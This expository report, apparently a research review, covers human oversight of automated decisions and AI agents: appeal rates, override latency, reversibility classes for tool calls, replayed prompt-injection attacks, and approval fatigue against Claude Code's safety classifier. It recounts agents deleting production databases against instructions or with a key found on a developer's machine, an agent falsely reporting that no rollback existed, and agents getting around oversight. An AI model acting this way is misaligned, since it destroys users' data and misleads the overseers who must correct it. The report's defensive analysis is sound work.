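The institution must also correct everyone affected by the same fault. Suppose a faulty formula wrongly refuses 10,000 people. At the correction rate in the first example, separate appeals would help about 860 of them. If the first successful appeal led the institution to rerun every case that used the formula, it could help all 10,000, even though few had appealed. This is easier with software than with a scattered group of officials, because software repeats a mistake consistently and usually leaves records of whom it affected.

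This kind of correction is harder when the system is opaque. A reviewer has to work out whether one person's file was wrong or the formula was wrong for everybody. Carney could tell with Robodebt because averaging is easy to understand. With a complex model, the institution may have to test many similar cases to tell which it was. Rerunning cases also doesn't help someone whose age a clerk mistyped, since that person still has to notice the mistake and appeal.

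### AI help with appeals

Since so few people appeal, help with writing an appeal could do more good than better hearings. A language model can read a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and draft a reply in minutes, and companies such as Claimable and Counterforce Health already offer this to American patients. In the first example, tripling the share of people who appeal from 12% to 36% would raise the correction rate from under 9% to about 26%. The gain would disappear if overloaded reviewers then accepted good appeals at only a third of the previous rate. An institution could use AI to answer the extra appeals, but the system that made the original decision would probably repeat its mistake.

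In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) wants AI to help the public and the courts examine what government agencies do. It could translate technical records into plain language and point out the assumptions on which a decision depends. Such a tool might have caught Robodebt's assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. But the government kept using averaging after its own lawyers and a tribunal member had objected, so a lack of understanding was not the only problem.

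Caputo also proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, its tests, how they monitor it and which version they used. A large enough change to the system would require a new legal procedure. Courts would base their deference to an agency on whether it had audited its AI properly, instead of on its expertise.

The record of versions would make it easier to find everyone affected by the same fault. Auditors could also fill the gap in the Medicare figures by checking a random sample of decisions that nobody had contested. But if a judge deferred to their findings in an individual claimant's case, better evidence about the system would make its remaining mistakes harder to overturn.

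## Whether a person can step in before harm becomes permanent

Even a good appeal comes too late to prevent harm that becomes permanent within minutes. For fast decisions, institutions often have someone watch the system and stop it when it goes wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, counts time among the things this person needs, along with good information and the power to change the result. Without enough time, the person can't use that information or power to prevent the harm.

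### The latency condition

The harm window is the time between a decision and the moment its harm becomes permanent. Override latency is the time a person needs to notice a wrong decision, understand it, decide what to do and act. Live human control works only if

override latency < harm window

Suppose an AI agent prepares a mailing to 5,000 customers and attaches a file containing all their home addresses. The mailing software holds every message for 30 minutes. An employee opens her copy after 12 minutes, takes 5 to realise what the file contains, 2 to decide whether to stop the mailing, and 1 to cancel it. She has stopped it after 20 minutes, with 10 to spare. If the software sent the messages immediately, customers could open the file within a minute, and she would be far too late even if she worked just as fast.

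Latency also varies from day to day. If the employee is in a long meeting one day in five, she will be too late to stop about one in five of these mistakes, however quick she usually is. Where only a timely stop can prevent the harm, the correction rate can't be higher than the share of mistakes that someone can stop within the window.

Some harm builds up gradually. If the messages went out evenly over an hour, cancelling after 20 minutes would still keep the file from two-thirds of the customers. The condition then applies to each message separately, and a faster response is useful even if it comes too late for some people.

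### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars drive themselves on easy roads and ask the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to do so, with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time ran from the warning, or from when the hazard appeared if there was no warning, until the driver intervened, usually by braking or steering.

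The studies supplied 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. In the slowest case, the car gave a 60-second countdown, so drivers had little reason to hurry.

| What made drivers slower | Average extra time |
|---|---|
| A warning they could only see, compared with one they could hear | 1.41 seconds |
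| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds |
| Having their eyes closed | 1.19 seconds |
| Taking over for the first time, compared with the second | 1.00 second |
| Other traffic | 0.49 seconds |

The figures for visual warnings, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. A slower takeover isn't always worse, because drivers with time to spare often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position.

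The averages don't show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to run out of time. In a simulator study of 26 people described in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. Zhang and colleagues note that some studies left out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone.

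*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) uses the term "takeover buffer" for the time the car allows minus the time the driver needs. This restates the latency condition, since a negative buffer means the driver is too late. The recommended allowances in the experiments it reviews range from 5 to 15 seconds. Ten seconds would leave the average driver a buffer of about 7 seconds, but the slowest driver in the simulator study would have needed nearly 16 seconds more.

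After taking the wheel, drivers also need time to regain good control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied 37 drivers in a simulator that switched off its automation either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away for ten seconds. Drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control and 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

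The drivers were not necessarily in danger throughout that time, since unsteady steering doesn't always cause a crash. But a test that measured only how long they took to touch the wheel would have made them look ready much too early. The same problem could arise with someone who overrides software, because pressing a stop button may be only the first step in correcting what went wrong.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

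In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff could not stop a faulty trading program in time. The program was ordinary software, not AI. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

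The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician updated seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a new type of order switched the function on. The function could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

In 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the program ran. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

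Staff could have noticed the fault before it did any damage. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account. They struggled to understand why, because the account held trades from several sources. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program. Technicians tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

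Nobody could have checked 1,500 trades a second, but if the program traded at a steady rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of the trades. Knight's staff noticed the problem early enough to limit the damage, but spent most of the time they had trying to understand it.

### Whether opacity slows people down

A person who can't tell why an AI system is taking an action may need longer to decide whether to stop it. An unusual action could be a mistake or a good response to something the person hasn't seen. If the person waits to find out, the harm may become permanent, but stopping every unusual action would also block good decisions.

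Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that limited understanding of how agents reason makes them harder to oversee, but they don't measure any delay. Knight's mixed account is a real example of missing information slowing people down. It is only one case, so it can't show how large the effect usually is, and Knight's staff faced several other problems at the same time.

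In driving research, Zhang and colleagues found that warnings showing where the hazard was did not make drivers take over sooner, although these warnings might still help them respond better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links head-up displays, which put information in the driver's line of sight, to takeover times about 15% shorter. These results are only indirect evidence about opacity, because knowing where a hazard is doesn't explain why a system acted as it did.

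A direct test would ask two groups to stop the same mistakes, give only one group the system's reasons, and compare their speed and accuracy. The group given reasons may not be faster, since reading an explanation takes time. A short alert such as "this payment goes to a new bank account" might help a reviewer more than the agent's full reasoning.

### Lengthening the harm window

If people are too slow, an institution can give them more time. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed up to four business days to make a payment, instead of one, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster is behind it. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or late fees it causes. Cooling-off periods work similarly after a purchase. EU law, for example, gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases.

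*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and carrying out tasks in stages for agents that operate a computer as a person would. An agent that moves a file to a recycle bin does almost the same job as one that deletes it, but a person can still recover the file a week later. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions likewise gives people time to recover a database.

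Delays also hold up people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a bank delays 1,000 payments of £2,000 each, 50 of them fraudulent, and customers recognise half of the frauds before the money leaves. The delay saves £50,000. If it causes an average of £20 of inconvenience for each genuine payment, it costs £19,000, so it is worthwhile. If only 10 of the payments were fraudulent, it would save £10,000 and cost almost £20,000. A bank therefore needs to choose carefully which payments to delay. Covering late fees won't fully compensate someone who loses a house because their deposit arrived late.

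More time can even make people less likely to respond. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may ignore a very early request to take over, thinking it is a false alarm.

A delay is also useless if nobody checks anything during it. Knight introduced its new code in stages over several days, which could have limited the effects of a mistake. But nobody checked whether all eight servers had received it, and the new type of order that exposed the fault did not arrive until 1 August.

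### Halting automatically

Where no practical delay would be long enough for a person to step in, software can stop the activity automatically. American stock exchanges use circuit breakers tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Before 3:25 p.m., all trading pauses for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Prices can fall in seconds, and a pause gives people time to work out why.

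A market-wide circuit breaker is a poor defence against a fault like Knight's, which pushed some shares up and others down. An SEC rule therefore requires brokers to have their own controls that block orders once they exceed preset financial limits. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic halt at the limit could have stopped the program within about a second. Instead, Knight relied on employees watching a screen that did not show the limit.

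Automatic halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. They closed the market early on two of their first four days, and the regulator then suspended them. The regulator thought some investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling, which would have made the falls worse.

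Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone has to specify in advance what will trigger an emergency stop, which is difficult when the agent works in unfamiliar situations. A spending limit is simple to write, but it won't stop an agent from sending a confidential file to the wrong person. Stopping must also be safe, since a car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane may cause the accident that braking was meant to prevent.

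### Holding part of an agent's task

Agents work much faster than people, and one agent may start several others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action in a long task, and that the points where they step in should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

What the person sees at those points also matters. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that someone who approves only the general plan can't catch an error in its details, such as a wrong account number. Someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They write that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

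Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk to people's health, safety or rights is unacceptable. But if the whole task stops whenever one action needs approval, companies have a reason to ask for fewer approvals. They therefore propose holding the irreversible action, and anything that needs its output, while the rest of the task continues.

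Suppose an agent is closing a company's monthly accounts and its manager is away for two hours.

| Step | What happens during the wait |
|---|---|
| Pay a supplier €40,000 | Held for approval |
| Send the supplier the payment's reference number | Held, because the number does not exist yet |
| Match the month's other receipts to bank records | Continues |
| Draft a report on unpaid customer invoices | Continues |

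Under the proposal, once the manager approves the payment, software checks the held steps against current information before they go ahead. If the supplier has changed its bank details in the meantime, for example, the approval may no longer be safe to use.

This gives the manager two hours to respond while delaying only two steps. Nannini and colleagues also want the limits on an agent to be enforced from outside it, because some agents have learned to get around oversight. If the agent decided when to wait, it could skip the wait.

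The proposal comes from an analysis of EU law, not from trials of working agents. Software that looks only for shared data can miss a step that depends on the payment without using its output. For example, the agent might delete its draft payment instructions because it expects the manager to approve. No information passes from the payment to the deletion, so the software would allow it. But if the manager refuses and asks for a corrected version, the deletion will have been a mistake.

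The company must also choose what happens if nobody answers. If the payment goes through automatically after two hours, a busy manager has no real control. If the agent cancels it, the supplier may stop deliveries. Nannini and colleagues say companies should record the consequences of not acting, including any deadlines, as well as those of acting. For a routine payment, cancelling is usually the better choice because someone can still pay the next day. For an urgent order of medicine, the company should find a second person who can approve it.

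### Who gets the blame

A company could name an employee as the overseer without giving them a realistic chance to intervene. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which Fink warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not have prevented. The company may then put less effort into other safeguards because it can blame the overseer.

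Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly require the organisations using those systems to put the developers' oversight measures in place. Those organisations must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority, but even a well-trained person can't prevent the harm without enough time to act.

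The latency condition offers a fairer way to assign responsibility. After an accident, an investigator could compare when the warning arrived with when the harm became permanent, and check what the overseer could see and do in that time. If a typical trained person would have needed 20 minutes and had only 2, the fault lies with whoever designed the oversight process. Estimates of the time needed should assume realistic working conditions, because someone who has already approved 200 harmless requests that day will probably be slower to notice a bad one than a volunteer in a short test.

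The SEC came close to this approach in the Knight case. A technician missed a server during an update, and employees failed to act on 97 emails, but the SEC brought its case against the company. It faulted Knight for having no second person check the update, no automatic limit on trading, and no instructions for disconnecting a faulty program.

An overseer who had a clear warning and enough time to act but ignored it is still at fault. Removing all personal responsibility could make overseers careless, while punishing every missed error could lead them to delay harmless actions to protect themselves. A company can reduce both problems by testing its overseers with planted mistakes before it relies on them. If most of them can't stop the mistakes in time, the company should change the system rather than look for faster overseers.

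## Whether an AI agent's actions can be sorted by reversibility in advance

To hold back an agent's irreversible actions while the rest of its task continues, software must identify those actions before the agent takes them. An office worker knows from experience that a deleted file can usually be restored from the recycle bin, but a sent email usually can't be taken back. Software has to work this out from the name of the tool the agent is about to use, the details the agent has filled in, and any other information it can get in time.

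### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as a command to delete a file. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Class | When it applies | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
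| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Making a booking that it can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or stay within a budget that a person has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Publishing a customer's address | Never act without a person's authorisation |

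R1 has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Rewriting a contract in a private folder can meet all three. If the folder automatically shares new versions with the client, the rewrite fails the third condition, however good the backup is.

Sending information to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because the recipient may already have saved a copy. A company that uses the scheme can lower the class of other actions if it documents a reason, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure.

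It is not always clear what counts as a disclosure. For example, moving a meeting in a shared calendar may notify every guest. Waghmare and Sufi treat such a notification as incidental and classify the action by whether the agent can move the meeting back. Someone who counts the notification as a disclosure would choose a higher class.

Each tool call gets the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. Some rules lower the class for safe uses of a powerful tool, such as previewing an edit without saving it. These rules have to identify the safe use exactly. For example, a rule can't treat every database command that begins with "SELECT" as safe, because such a command normally only reads data but can also run a function that changes it.

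### How well the labels hold up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools with AI assistance, putting 333 in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels.

| Draft label | Tools rated in the review | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
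| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The review mostly confirmed the labels for harmless and irreversible tools, but not those for tools in between. The overall match rate is low partly because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. If the rated tools are typical of their classes, about 74% of the labels in the full list would match.

The disagreement about R1 matters most in practice, because agents have to ask a person before using a tool rated R2 or higher. An agent could use all 31 tools that the draft labels R1 without asking, but under the review's ratings it would have to ask for 30 of them. Across the sample, 67 of the review's ratings were higher than the draft's and 6 were lower. The reviewer sometimes assumed that outsiders would see a change, or that someone else would have to help reverse it.

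This check wasn't independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Two people working separately might agree more often or less often.

Tool developers also publish their own hints, such as whether a tool only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. For 61 tools, the hints and labels led to different answers about whether the agent should ask a person. The hints cannot mark an action as compensable, so they could never match an R2 label.

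### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different rules would have paused it to ask for approval. In 949 of the runs, testers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of the 47 to a particular action.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
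|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to reversibility class, taking account of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility rule did better than the read/write rule only because it treated visits to websites as possible disclosures. An attacker can tell an agent to open a web address that contains stolen text, and whoever runs the website can read the text from the address. The rule therefore requires an agent that has read any data to ask before visiting an unapproved site. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the reversibility rule stopped only 18 of the 29 actions, the same number as the read/write rule.

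All 11 of the extra actions came from tests in a simulated version of Slack, a workplace chat program. But the stricter rule also raised the number of requests in harmless Slack runs from 34 to 47. A small fall in another set of tests partly offset this increase.

Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the total number of approval requests. One likely reason is that only 31 of the 203 labelled tools that do more than read qualify for R1, so the rule can exempt few changes from approval.

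A replay also can't show what would have happened after a request for approval. The person might have approved the attack, or the agent might have tried something else after a refusal. The result shows that the rule would have triggered a request at the right moment in these 29 runs, but not that it would have prevented the attacks.

### When an undo erases someone else's work

Even a correct R1 label can go out of date, because restoring an old copy of a shared file also erases any later work on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. The simplest restored the saved copy. A more careful one did this only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third compared the versions and tried to remove only the agent's changes.

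| Colleague's later edit | Put the saved copy back | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Remove only the agent's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit undone | Agent's edit undone | Agent's edit undone |
| In another paragraph | Agent's edit undone, colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit undone, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Agent's edit undone, colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept |

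Each result was the same in all four test files. The careful methods protected the colleague's work partly by not undoing anything, so a person would still have to resolve the conflict.

Git, a program that keeps the history of a software project, stores changes as commits. An agent can usually undo its own commit by moving the project back one step. But if a colleague has since added a commit, doing this removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's mistake in place. In another test, the agent committed while Git was partway through combining two versions of a project. The undo restored the files but lost Git's record of what it had been combining.

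In the database program SQLite, an agent created a table by mistake, someone else added a row to it, and an undo deleted both the table and the new row. This loss would be harder to notice because the database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the "before" and "after" states would have reported a perfect recovery. Checking for later additions before deleting the table prevented the loss but left the unwanted table in place.

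The researchers built these small tests to look for failures, and the edits were made one at a time. The tests don't show how often an undo destroys work in real companies, but a team that shares files with agents should expect it to happen.

### Looking for a way back before acting

A fixed label can't account for what is in a database today. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to reverse each action just before an agent takes it. An expert first writes down which tools can undo which others, under what conditions and with what loss. When the agent proposes an action, the program uses this list and the current data to build a sequence of steps that should reverse it.

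Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores close to 1, one that leaves a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its worst step:

score of the sequence = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

POLAR blocks the action if it can't find a complete sequence or if the lowest score of any step in the sequence is below 0.80. A sequence with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 would pass, but a single irreversible step would reduce the sequence's score to 0. Using the lowest score avoids the problem in Canada's questionnaire, where good answers to other questions can outweigh a permanent harm.

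Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They scored how well the agents completed their tasks, from 0 to 1. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on the shop tasks, one of them by 0.24.

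One plausible reason is that POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. It classed these actions as irreversible, but they may have been what the customer wanted. An irreversible action isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent that can never take one can't finish many ordinary jobs.

The gains on the airline tasks may also have come mostly from blocking more actions rather than from finding ways to undo them. In a separate test with one model, the researchers removed so much of the expert's list that POLAR blocked nearly every change to a booking. This version improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full one. POLAR also never carries out the recovery steps to check that they work, and Kang and colleagues point out that how well an agent completes a task does not measure how much harm was prevented.

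### What an agent believes and what it has done

The user may also change the instructions halfway through a task. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's beliefs from its effects on the world. Software can always roll back the beliefs by deleting the later part of the text the agent works from, but that doesn't unsend an email or cancel a hotel booking. Rolling back only the beliefs can cause new mistakes, since an agent that has lost its record of a payment might make it again.

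Suppose a user asks an agent to organise an indoor dinner, then decides on an outdoor barbecue after the agent has emailed a proposal to the guests. The method in *Revisable by Design* looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that the agent can't exactly undo, which here is the email. It returns the agent to the point just before that action, has it send a correction, and replans from there. The agent keeps the useful research it did earlier.

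Zhai and colleagues compared several responses to a change of instructions in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. A second copy of the model graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Average quality | Earlier steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
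| Undo what it can and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Have the final instructions from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and wasted far less work. Both gave clearly worse results than having the right instructions from the beginning, so recovery could only partly substitute for avoiding the conflict. The tools were simulated and already labeled by reversibility, so the experiment tested what an agent can do with good labels but not whether anyone can produce them.

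Zhai and colleagues would classify a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would classify the same email as irreversible if it gave information to an outsider. Either answer can be right. A second email largely fixes a mistake about the time of a dinner, but it can't fix the disclosure of a patient's test result. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so a label on the tool alone can't show whether a particular email can be undone.

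### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents do things they can't undo. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its programming interface, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. It used its own model, Claude, to classify each call, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example.

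This is much lower than the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled R4, but Anthropic's figure is a share of calls, and agents read and edit files constantly while using riskier tools less often. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and an agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for more than one that sends a single message.

Claude judged each call separately, so it couldn't tell whether several harmless-looking calls added up to something permanent. Anthropic also couldn't see everything in its customers' systems. Some of the actions may have been tests with no real effect, and a customer may have had a backup or a later human check that did not appear in the data.

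The share of actions that are irreversible is also a poor measure of their share of the harm. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and a reversible mistake costs €5 to fix while an irreversible one costs €5,000. If 8 of 1,000 actions are irreversible, the expected cost is about €50 from the reversible actions and €400 from the irreversible ones. Less than 1% of the actions would then account for almost 90% of the expected cost.

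Even a small share of irreversible actions adds up over long tasks. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the figure lower, but anyone who gives an agent long tasks still can't treat irreversible actions as a rare exception.

### Three deleted databases

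Agents can also be wrong about whether their actions can be undone. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds programs from users' descriptions. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had told it not to make changes. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data.

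Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack points out that Replit's own introductory guide described a rollback that included database changes. The agent's mistake made the loss look worse than it was. An agent that wrongly promised a rollback could do more damage, because someone might approve an action that can't be undone. Whoever classifies an action should therefore check the recovery method without relying on the agent's description of it.

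In April 2026, an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a database on Railway that belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, one command removed the database and its backups, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent had used an access key it found on a developer's computer.

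Although Railway recovered the data, PocketOS could not have done this alone, so the deletion would have been R3 at best under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme. PocketOS also could not have counted on Railway's help. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that a deletion through the same interface on 13 April was permanent.

Railway had added its 48-hour undo by 1 May, so a label given to a command in early April would have been too strict a month later. Even with the undo, restoring a database doesn't recover the bookings a rental business lost while its system was down.

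In a third and worse deletion, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Deleting a test database may be routine and harmless, so the deletion's correct reversibility class depended on which database the agent was connected to. After Lemkin's case, Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which makes this kind of mistake less likely.

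### Tools, context and sequence

A developer can label a tool in advance by the worst thing it can do. For example, a tool that can only read a local file can't delete it, while one that publishes text on a public website always discloses something. The review of Waghmare and Sufi's labels found the most agreement on clear cases like these. Such labels are a sensible default, particularly if unknown tools start in the strictest class.

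Lowering the class usually requires software to check, at the moment of the action, whether a complete backup exists, who can see the change, and how long the undo will remain available. The reversibility of even a simple action, such as closing a browser tab, can depend on such details. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. When the page saved each change as the user typed, the text came back in every browser.

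The scheme can move an action to R1 if the company's software confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. If saving fails, the stricter class applies. The precaution is sound, but it saved people little work in the replay. Of the 59 times an agent added text to a file, 15 qualified for the lower class, but 14 of those were in runs with planted malicious instructions, so the backups spared people only one approval request in the 1,209 harmless runs.

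Some combinations of actions are irreversible even if each action seems easy to undo. Suppose an agent switches off a folder's automatic backups, which anyone can switch on again, and then overwrites a file in the folder. Someone labelling both actions in advance might have classed overwriting the file as reversible because of the backups. Software would have to classify each new action in light of what the agent has already done, as Waghmare and Sufi's rule does for web visits after the agent has read data.

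An action's reversibility class can also change after the agent has acted. If an agent deletes a Railway database at nine on Monday morning, the customer can undo the deletion until nine on Wednesday morning. But if a colleague starts work on a replacement on Tuesday, undoing the deletion may become harmful before then. A company that relies on reversibility therefore needs a current list of its agents' recent actions, with the time each undo expires and a warning when someone else's work depends on the change.

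## Who should approve an agent's irreversible actions, and when autonomy should grow

Once software has identified an agent's irreversible actions, most designs have a person decide whether each one should go ahead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that rates every action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. Asking helps only if the person notices the bad requests and refuses them.

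### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people would approve a dangerous command from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in a permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

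The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested the commands in auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

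If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers blocked 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of the others. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses rather than 6.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless.

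In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. Among reviewers who had checked the work of several coding agents, approval rates rose over time by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of three agents. The similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed, though all three agents may also have improved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

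Adding approval steps can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer about five actions a day with one that sends about five hundred. In the second system, routine requests use up the attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one.

### How the classifier works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check by the classifier, and it can also edit files inside the user's project unchecked because the project's version history lets the user review those edits. Other actions, such as system commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a language model. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case more slowly before deciding.

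The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which keeps out malicious instructions in them. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID or made it up.

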